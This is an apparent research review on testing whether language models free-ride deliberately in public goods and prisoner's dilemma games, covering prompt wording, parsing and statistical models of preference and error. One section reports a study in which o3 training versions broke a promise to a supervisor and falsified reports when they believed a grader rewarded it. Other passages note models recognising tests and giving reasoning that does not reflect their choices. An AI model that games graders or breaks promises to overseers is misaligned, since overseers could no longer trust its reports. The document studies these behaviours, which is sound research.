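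Replies that the software cannot read are a bigger problem. In the prisoner's dilemma of Ye and colleagues, the program retried once and, if that failed, recorded a defection. This keeps the game going but records formatting errors as selfish moves. If a public goods game recorded unreadable replies as zero, a model that always tried to give 10 tokens but broke the format 30% of the time would appear to give 7 on average and to free-ride in 30% of its decisions. In a repeated game, its partners might then retaliate, and its later defections could be genuine responses to that retaliation, even though it never chose the move that provoked it.

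Ye and colleagues logged every parsing failure, which makes it possible to check how many defections the software recorded because it could not parse a reply. Researchers who use such a rule should report that number for each version of the prompt, because changing the format may affect how often parsing fails as well as what the model chooses.

### Whether any wording is neutral

A model probably has no natural behaviour that a sufficiently neutral prompt would reveal, though all these comparisons seem to assume it does. Developers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, and this training still shapes a model's choices when the prompt states no goal. Telling a model to make the choice it most prefers is also an instruction, and it presupposes that the model has a preference.

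An evaluator without a neutral prompt can still learn something by using several prompts whose cues point in different directions. If a model gives nothing under all of them, no single cue can explain all its answers. Suppose one model gives 0, 1, 0 and 2 tokens under four wordings, while another gives 0, 12, 3 and 20. The first tends to free-ride, at least across these wordings. The second gives 8.75 tokens on average, but its answers vary too much for that average to reliably predict its answer to a fifth wording.

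The wordings have to state the payoffs correctly, without praising an option or suggesting a number. Ye and colleagues separate changes that should be irrelevant, such as turning a paragraph into a list, from those that could reasonably affect people too, such as moral language. They call a finding implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant change overturns it, and scope-limited if it holds only in some of the relevant conditions. They accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to such choices, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for them.

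Some recent models seem fairly stable. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that eight of nine models defected virtually every time in a basic one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The oldest model, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Some models also behaved consistently when the researchers changed the payoffs or the framing. However, each rate comes from only ten samples, and a model with a 25% chance of cooperating in each sample would still defect in all ten about 6% of the time.

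Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cooperated instead of defecting when the prompt merely mentioned that a score for their similarity to the other player existed but was unavailable. They may have taken this as a hint about how to play. They may also have reasonably inferred that the players were similar, since whoever measured the similarity may have had reason to expect it.

### Recognising the game

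A model may also give the same answer under every wording because it recognises a famous game and recalls how people usually play it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by disguising the prisoner's dilemma step by step. Four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself.

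When asked for an immediate answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They still did so when the researchers removed that statement or the game's name, or rescaled the payoffs. This steady cooperation broke down only when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Cooperating steadily with a copy scores well across 50 rounds, so it was not necessarily a mistake. But a player who had worked this out from the payoffs would have cooperated under the neutral labels too.

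The models did not play like competent selfish players under neutral labels either. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games and the worst in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models have the competence to play an equilibrium but that a habit triggered by certain words suppresses it. These results suggest that the models also lacked competence.

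Neutral labels can still bias a model's choices if it tends to pick whichever option comes first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos raise this possibility for a coordination game in which pairs nearly always settled on the outcome that one player preferred. Swapping the options in half of the games would show whether their order matters.

A stronger model may recognize the game even when the actions are renamed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* called them Blue and Yellow, but anyone familiar with the game can still recognize it from the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. An experimenter could ask a separate copy of the model to identify the game, and change the numbers and the story until it no longer can. Disguising the game can also make it harder to follow, as opaque labels may have done in the AI race of Pham and colleagues, so the comprehension check should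 use the disguised version.

### Playing for a presumed grader

A model that recognises a test may try to give the answer the examiner wants. In a social dilemma, it might contribute nothing if it expects a test of rationality, or everything if it expects a test of cooperation. Neither choice would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this tendency in OpenAI models. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, where a grader is the process that scores a model's outputs. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

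Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is not a reliable test, because the model may not believe it or may realise it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences was a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour while users or the developer wanted the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

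The method requires the grader's preference to conflict with what the users or the developer want. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might assume that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to please them. When the preferences conflict, a copy that follows the grader must go against the users or the developer.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

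| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and the developer. The method identified the right target in most tests, but in three of four coding tests the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader.

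The experiments involved coding and honesty, and the saved versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, so these results do not show that any model free-rides to please a grader. But an evaluator who can fine-tune a model could adapt the method to a public goods game. One copy would be trained to believe that graders reward selfish play while developers want cooperation, and the other to believe the reverse. If the first copy gave 2 tokens and the second gave 18, most of the model's apparent selfishness or generosity would depend on its beliefs about the grader. If both gave about 2, and the evaluator had checked that both copies had absorbed the new beliefs and still understood the payoffs, a wish to please the grader would be an unlikely explanation for the low contributions.

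## Evidence that free-riding is deliberate

The controls so far work by elimination. If an agent gives nothing under every wording, passes a comprehension check and does not change its play to please a grader, strategic free-riding is the main explanation left. Strategic free-riding can also be tested more directly, because a strategic agent should hold back when that raises its payoff and contribute when contributing does. Confusion or habit would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

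| What to look for | What a strategic free-rider does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to incentives | Contributes once its own payoff favours it | The prompt told it to maximise its payoff |
| Timing | Defects when nobody can retaliate | It expects its partner to defect then too |
| Generous partners | Gives less to partners who keep giving anyway | It only wants the group to reach a target |
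| Rewording | Acts the same when only the words change | It repeats a remembered answer |
| Stated reasons | Explains its choice by its own gain | It made up the reason after choosing |

Each of the five signs could have a cause other than deliberate free-riding. Those causes differ from sign to sign, so an agent that shows all five is hard to explain unless its free-riding is deliberate.

### Moving to where nobody can punish

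In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents chose each round whether to join the institution with sanctions. After the contributions, its members could spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, an agent that gives nothing instead of 20 tokens saves 15.4 tokens but loses 18 if the others assign it six punishment tokens. Contributing can therefore be the selfish choice in that institution. Without sanctions, an agent always earns the most in a single round by giving nothing, provided the institution has at least two members.

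| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 51% |
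| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 69% |

The bottom five are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models become free-riders. However, only the two o1 models gave 5 tokens or fewer in most decisions, and the o1-preview figures come from a single run. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave about 10 tokens a round whatever happened, which looks more like a default choice than free-riding.

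The best evidence of strategic free-riding comes from an o1-mini agent. It joined the sanctioning institution in the first round, gave 10 tokens and ended up with about −10.7 tokens after the others punished it. It then moved to the institution without sanctions and gave nothing, explaining that nobody could enforce cooperation there and that free-riding maximised its payoff. Its choice of institution, contribution and stated reason are consistent with each other. However, the agent also justified staying there by comparing its payoffs from the two institutions, so learning from payoffs would explain the move equally well.

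The prompts did not state a goal, so the agents were not obeying an order to be selfish. But the prompt for choosing an institution asked for "the best strategy to follow moving forward", and agents saw their total payoff and their rank in earlier rounds. An agent could easily conclude that it was supposed to earn the most. In Andreoni's experiment, showing people their rank roughly halved contributions, even though rank did not affect how much money they received.

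Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report a comprehension test, and the agents' explanations suggest that some misunderstood the payoffs. A Llama agent argued that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff". With all seven agents in one institution, each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver, so giving everything maximises the agent's own payoff only if the others reward it generously. The agent did mention possible rewards, but it may still have given partly because it misunderstood the payoffs.

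An o1-preview agent correctly calculated that it would earn 52 tokens if it were alone in the sanctioning institution and contributed everything. But it also claimed that contributing everything was best regardless of what others did. If one other agent had joined, contributing all 20 tokens would have left it 4 tokens worse off than contributing nothing, before any rewards or punishments.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 categories. Among the models whose cooperation grew, 92% of explanations for contribution decisions included arguments for cooperation and 0.1% gave free-riding as a reason. For o1-mini, both figures were 28%. Economic arguments, such as maximising payoffs, were about equally common, appearing in 86% of the first group's explanations and 92% of o1-mini's. The explanations differed more in beliefs about how to get a high payoff than in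 the desire for one.

Two further checks with o1-mini gave mixed results. When the prompt described the game as a community project, agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 46% of decisions, down from 69%. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, average contributions fell from 27% to 7%. With a higher multiplier, the giver loses less and the others gain more, so neither selfishness nor concern for others would lead an agent to give less. Each check was a single run with seven agents that influence one another, so chance could explain much of either change.

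The design rules out some explanations for free-riding. Nobody told the agents to be selfish, and they could not build a personal reputation across rounds because the experimenters reshuffled their identities each time. The published prompts gave the current round but not the total, so agents could not plan to defect in the last one. But the agents may still have followed an implied goal, misunderstood the payoffs or recalled a textbook answer.

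### Defecting in the last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

The pooled averages are hard to interpret. In one of the ten games, players choose whether to visit a crowded bar, and it is unclear which choice counts as cooperating. Also, according to the supplement, the public goods games multiply total contributions by the MPCR, which is below 1, and then share the result. Taken literally, this would mean that contributing reduces the group's total payoff.

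The pattern over time is more informative. The prompt included the game's length of ten rounds, and the program labeled the two options with neutral letters that it varied at random. Nine of the stronger models played only against scripted partners, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The table shows how often selected models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
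|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Against tit-for-tat, a player's choice of when to start defecting gives these totals:

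| When the player defects | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| Only in round 10 | 32 |
| In rounds 9 and 10 | 30 |
| In every round | 14 |

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round. To do this deliberately, a player must keep track of the round, know that defecting earns more in the short run, and expect a partner to retaliate if rounds remain. A player who chose at random would not stop cooperating in exactly that round, and learning from payoffs would normally produce a gradual decline. The drop in cooperation also can't be a reaction to partners changing their behaviour, because scripts like tit-for-tat follow the same rule in every round.

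A low average cooperation rate is weaker evidence than the timing of defection because many things can produce it. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time, which could be a strategy, a habit or a remembered answer. Playing this way against tit-for-tat also earns less than half of what a patient selfish player could earn. The timing also seems more stable than the average. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of rounds overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36%, but neither ever cooperated in round ten.

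Affonso calls the Gemini pattern strategic exploitation and compares it to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. The models' written explanations also changed. They often used the words "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, and used "defect" more often in round ten.

However, defecting in the last round may be defensive. A player who would cooperate with a cooperator may still defect if it expects its partner to defect. To test for this, an experimenter could tell the model that its partner has already committed to cooperating in the last round. A defensive player would then cooperate, while a selfish player would still defect.

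The model may also have learned from game theory texts that players defect in the last round. Changing the length of the game would not rule this out, since a model could apply the rule to any stated ending, but it would show whether the model responds to the ending or only to the number ten. A game with no stated end is another useful comparison. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, and 89 to 95% of choices were cooperative throughout. The paper's first version mistakenly compared this result with the prediction for a known ending, and the second version corrected it. Steady cooperation without a stated ending does not show whether a model would defect when retaliation is impossible.

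Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in the last round in 56 to 59% of games. Affonso suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 57% for Opus 4.6 also largely reflects how many of the scripts were cooperating, because the model cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and under 5% of the time after a partner defected. It seems to have treated round ten like any other round. Affonso reports that Anthropic's stronger models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, so in the last round they gave up 2 points they could have taken without risk. To find out whether they noticed, an experimenter could ask a separate copy which option earns more in round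 ten. A model that answers correctly but cooperates anyway is more likely to value cooperation.

Each of the stronger models played each scripted partner only once per game. Affonso planned to test other stories and goals but did not run those tests at scale, so we don't know whether the timing would stay the same with different wording. Even translation can affect behavior. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English.

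Last-round defection is not universal. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less. Adding costly punishment, which usually raises human contributions, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where the researchers could make the comparison. A selfish player has more reason to contribute when others can punish it, so these four models show little sign of acting strategically.

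The newest models Affonso tested are no longer the strongest available in late 2026, and cooperation has changed sharply between generations. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. An evaluator would have to repeat the last-round test for each new model.

### Cooperating again when it pays

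If a model defects because it understands its incentives, it should cooperate once cooperation gives it a higher payoff. *CoopEval* tested this with six models in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a game in which two travellers try to undercut each other's claims. In the one-shot versions, the five modern models defected nearly every time, including two that did not use extended reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

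The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. Defecting was the correct way to follow that instruction, so it is weak evidence of how the models would play without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in these games but cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. That difference could come from the repetition, the stated goal or both.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation serve a player's own interest. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

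| Mechanism | How it works | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | Players also see how their partner's past partners behaved | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | Players change partners and see each partner's recent games | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability | 59% |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
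| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their choices | 80% |

Contracts show most clearly how the incentives change. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting whatever the other player does, so cooperating is always the better choice.

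A model that always defects out of habit would not have recovered in this way. The models also had to propose the contracts themselves, and 81% of their proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. Writing such a contract requires working out why players would otherwise defect and how large a payment would stop them, so these proposals are better evidence of understanding than any number of defections in the original game.

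The wording of the prompt could still explain part of the recovery, because mentioning a contract may suggest that players should cooperate. An experimenter could test this by including a contract with a payment too small to make cooperating the better choice. With a payment of half a point, defecting on a cooperator still earns 2.5 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. A model that cooperates under this contract is responding to the idea of an agreement rather than to the payoffs.

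The results for repetition look less strategic at first, because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed when the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90%. But a selfish player facing a partner who stops cooperating for good after one defection should cooperate whenever

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of another round. This holds when $\delta$ is at least one half, so a selfish player had no reason to change its behaviour in the range the researchers tested. A test at 30% would be more informative.

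The reputation results are harder to explain as strategy. Cooperation tended to rise when another round became less likely, even though a reputation is worth less in that case. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They may have had trouble interpreting the long histories, or may have been reacting to concerns about what their new partners would do, a common theme in their explanations.

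### Whether stated reasons explain the choice

A model's written reasoning can reveal a mistake that its choice hides, as the Llama agent's explanation did. It could also reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' actions, reasoning and messages to other players in 24 games, and found cases where a model cooperated while reasoning opportunistically. People were more consistent across all three than the models were. But the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models they tested, to score the reasoning.

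A model that reasons correctly may still not act on its reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model repeatedly chose between buttons with unknown average rewards. The prompt told it to score every button with a standard formula that favours high rewards but adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and then to choose based on the scores.

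The model identified the button with the highest score 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was correct, it chose that button only 21% of the time. More often (58%), it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. A different goal probably doesn't explain this, because the prompt specified both the formula and how to use it. Further training that rewarded good choices led the smallest version of Gemma 2 to try more of the buttons.

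This was a small model by current standards and the task was not a social dilemma, but similar gaps appear in games. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". In a study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an o1-preview agent argued for contributing 20 tokens in the last round and then contributed 10. In the pool game, models answered questions about average payoffs correctly but did not change how they played. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would expect different choices in all three cases.

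Even when the reasoning and the choice agree, the reasoning may not have caused the choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. A model could therefore follow a pre-filled contribution of 0 and explain its choice with an argument about free-riding. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the most common mismatch across nine open-weight models was a model continuing to reason after it had settled on an answer.

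*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites studies finding that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The reasoning is therefore probably less reliable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which a strong model can solve at once, than in a fishing game that requires planning several months ahead. For the same reason, a short explanation does not show that a model failed to consider its incentives.

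Evaluators often cannot see a model's full reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) notes that developers of closed models hide the original reasoning. It used a custom tool to get models to write out intermediate steps, and found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down only the crucial ones and handled simple steps internally. The explanations that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues coded were likewise short justifications that the prompt requested, and o1 and o3-mini wrote theirs after hidden reasoning. Agents also saw their own earlier justifications in later rounds, so repeated appeals to free-riding may partly be a model staying consistent with what it had written.

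An experimenter who can edit a model's reasoning can test whether it affects the model's choice, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends. Suppose a model contributes nothing after reasoning that each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens. The experimenter could change the return in the reasoning to 1.25, adjust the conclusions that follow from it and let the model finish. If the model now contributes everything, the reasoning can influence its choice. If it still contributes nothing, it may have decided before writing the calculation or noticed that the new number contradicts the prompt.

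Asking the model afterwards why it changed its contribution would not be a good substitute. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models often fail to acknowledge reasoning that affected their answers. A model's denial that it was thinking about its own payoff is therefore weak evidence against strategic free-riding, especially if the model contributes whenever contributing raises its own payoff and stops in the last round.

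## Estimating preferences and errors together

A player that contributes exactly when doing so raises its own payoff, and stops in the last round, is easy to interpret. Most players are harder to interpret because they contribute something in most situations, and the same player may both care a little about others and make mistakes. Economists handle such mixtures with a statistical model of choice that includes both preferences and errors, and they estimate the size of each from the player's decisions.

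### The logit choice model

The usual starting point is the logit model. It assigns a value $v_a$ to each action $a$ and assumes that a player picks better actions more often, without always picking the best one:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta v_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v_b}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the player's choice precision. When $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As it rises, the player picks the most valuable action more often, and mistakes that lose a lot of value become rarer than mistakes that lose little.

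To let the player care about others, the model adds their payoffs to the value of an action, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. Suppose four players each choose whether to give a single token. At an MPCR of $m$, giving costs the player $1-m$ and pays the other three $3m$ between them, so its value compared with keeping the token is

$$-(1-m)+3m\alpha$$

At an MPCR of 0.4, giving lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' combined payoff by 1.2. A selfish player with a precision of 1 has a predicted probability of giving of $1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or 35.4%. A player who puts a weight of 0.25 on the others' payoffs values giving at $-0.6+0.3=-0.3$. With a precision of 2, this player has the same predicted probability of giving, because $2\times(-0.3)=-0.6$.

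Watching these two players for a thousand rounds at this MPCR would not tell them apart, and any other weight below one half would fit equally well with a suitable precision. At an MPCR of 0.8, however, the selfish player gives 45.0% of the time and the other gives 69.0%. Two payoff settings are enough to recover both the weight and the precision, provided the model has no other parameters.

It may also need to include what economists call warm glow, the pleasure some people may get from giving regardless of how it affects others. The third player below is indifferent to others' earnings but gets pleasure worth 0.43 tokens from each token it gives.

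| Player | Precision | Weight on others | Warm glow | MPCR 0.4, four players | MPCR 0.8, four players | MPCR 0.8, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35.4% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Cares about others | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 35.4% | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| Enjoys giving | 3.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 35.4% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

In a group of four, varying the MPCR can't distinguish the player who cares about others from the player who enjoys giving, because both are predicted to behave the same way at every MPCR. Reducing the group to two does distinguish them. With one beneficiary instead of three, the player who cares about others has less reason to give, while the player who enjoys giving has as much reason as before.

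Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, applied the logit model to the standard game. In this model, errors alone make contributions rise with the MPCR, since mistakes then cost less, but not with group size. In their data, average contributions at an MPCR of 0.3 rose from 6% of the endowment in groups of four to 23% in groups of ten and 58% in groups of forty. Their estimates imply that a player would give up about 7 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar. But at an MPCR of 0.75 there was no group-size effect, and estimates from those games alone showed no sign of altruism.

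They also point out that the "error" in such a model can be interpreted as confusion or bad arithmetic, or as a part of the player's preferences that the experimenter can't see, such as a passing mood. The mathematics is the same for both, so low precision is not a measurement of confusion.

### New payoffs in every round

*Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1993) describes a design that gives each player many different incentives. Each round, players learned what a token was worth to them if they kept it, a value drawn at random from 1 to 20. Giving the token away paid each of the four group members, including the giver, a fixed 3, 6, 10 or 15. A selfish player should give when they would earn more from giving the token than from keeping it. Because the two values varied separately, the experimenters could look for the point where each player switched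 from giving to keeping.

The design also measures carelessness directly. When the public value exceeded the private one, giving was best for both the player and the group, but players kept tokens in 4% of these decisions. When the public value was 3 and the private value was above 12, the player lost more by giving than the whole group gained. Experienced players gave once in 129 decisions of this kind.

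How generous the players looked depended on how the analysis treated errors. One model assumed that everyone used the same cutoff and made mistakes at a constant rate. In its best fit, players gave if the private value was at most 1.1 times the public value, which is close to pure selfishness. This model misclassified 12.5% of decisions. A second model, in which mistakes were more likely near the cutoff, put the cutoff at 1.64 for inexperienced players and 1.40 for experienced ones. Both models were fitted to the same data, so some of what looked like generosity in the second was error in the first.

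The published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), tested directly for warm glow and altruism. It found warm glow that differed between people and was small on average, and it rejected altruism. Anderson and colleagues, who had found the opposite in other data, doubted that the two results conflict. The average warm glow was about 2.2 units, so a typical player would give if the private value exceeded the public value by less than that. Anderson and colleagues' altruism estimate implies that a player would give if the private value exceeded the public value by less than about 20%. The two rules make clearly different predictions for only three of the 80 possible pairs of values, and in one of those three the player had less than two cents at stake.

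Varying the payoffs may also change how people play. In the 1993 data, players followed the selfish rule in every round of 118 of 256 ten-round sequences, compared with 7 of 76 in earlier experiments with constant payoffs. When Palfrey and Prisbrey ran a session with constant payoffs in their own laboratory, the usual high and declining contributions returned. They had no explanation for the difference. Perhaps a new value each round makes people look at the payoffs. If so, a design that helps estimate errors also removes some of them, and the estimates may not apply to the ordinary game.

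### Separating the cost of giving from its benefit

Raising the MPCR makes giving cheaper and more useful to others at once. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the two by letting a contributed token pay one amount to the giver and another to each of the other players. Thirty-two students made ten one-shot decisions with 25 tokens each, and saw no results in between. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. These are the average contributions in groups of four:

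| Giver gets back, per token | Each other player gets | Tokens given, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 2 cents | 4.9 |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 10.7 |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 10.6 |
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 10.5 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 14.3 |

The first and third rows are an ordinary public goods game at MPCRs of 0.4 and 0.8. Contributions doubled at the higher MPCR, but they also doubled in the second row, where only the giver's own return went up. In this comparison, the whole effect of the MPCR seems to come from the lower cost of giving. The benefit to others also mattered when it changed by more. Increasing it from 2 to 6 cents, with the cost of giving unchanged, raised contributions from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens. Neither errors nor warm glow would produce this increase by themselves.

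The logit estimates agree. A typical student would give up 10 cents for another person to gain a dollar, and choices were noisy. In the first row of the table, one more token costs the giver 3 cents and brings the others 6 cents in total, so with a weight of 0.10 on others' gains, its value to the giver is −2.4 cents. At the estimated precision, each contribution level is therefore only about 12% less likely than the level one token lower. The model predicts an average contribution of 6.4 tokens, somewhat more than the students gave. Replacing altruism with warm glow worsened the fit. When the model included both, the warm-glow estimate was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero.

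Even so, a single weight on others' earnings is too simple. In two of the decisions, a contributed token gave other people 6 cents in total. Students gave 7.7 tokens when one person received all 6 cents and 4.9 when three people received 2 cents each. The model predicts 6.4 in both cases. A curved version, in which the value of another cent depends on how much people already have, came closer but still predicted too small a gap.

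Individual estimates were much less precise than the average. Among the 29 students who ever gave anything, the weight ranged from −0.5 to 0.45. Six of the estimates were negative, which would mean spite, but only one was statistically distinguishable from zero. Ten decisions are too few to estimate one person's weight precisely, but an experimenter can collect thousands from a language model.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

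Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, took advantage of this in October 2026. Their Preference-Behavior Model extends the logit approach to games with several rounds. Its first part describes what the agent wants. If the agent ends the game with $X$ tokens, its partner with $Y$, and the environment with a gain or loss of $E$, the outcome is worth

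$$U=\tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\right\}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the weight on money, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. The weight of 0.25 on others in the four-player example corresponds to a share of 0.2, since 0.2 is a quarter of 0.8. The agent dislikes unequal earnings if $\theta_{eq}$ is positive and seeks them if it is negative. Its concern for the environment is $\theta_{env}$. The absolute values of the three main weights must add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling all three and halving the precision would leave every prediction unchanged, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which set of values was correct.

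The second part describes how the agent gets from wants to choices, in five steps:

1. Discounting makes each later round count for less than the one before it.
2. On some share of decisions, $\omega$, the agent plans only one step and ignores later rounds altogether.
3. Precision determines how reliably it picks the action with the highest value, as in the logit model.
4. A repetition bias makes its previous action more likely, or less likely if the bias is negative.
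5. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent lapses and picks any of the eleven possible actions at random.

The probability of an action is then

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are the probabilities under full and one-step planning. Suppose a full plan would lead the agent to give 10 tokens 80% of the time, and a one-step plan 20% of the time. If a quarter of its decisions are one-step and it lapses 11% of the time, the model predicts that it gives 10 tokens about 59% of the time.

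Abels and colleagues search for the combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices most probable. They report a range for each estimate because different combinations often explain the choices almost equally well. For example, a low contribution may reflect little concern for the partner or little attention to later rounds. Their starting assumptions give more weight to agents that plan ahead and choose reliably, so when the data fit both explanations about equally well, the method tends to attribute an odd choice to a preference.

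### Three games and 24 personas

The agents played a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which both players can lose part of their money if their joint contribution is too small, and a game in which overuse depletes a shared resource. Each game paired one language model with one scripted partner and lasted one to five rounds. Both players received ten new tokens each round. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as always giving 5 or copying the model's last move.

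The public goods game had separate returns for the giver and the partner, as in the experiment of Goeree and colleagues. Contributing helped the environment in some versions and harmed it in others, so a model that cared about its partner would sometimes choose differently from one that cared about the environment. Each game had 500 scenarios. The models played 100 of them ten times each, to show how much their choices varied when the scenario stayed the same.

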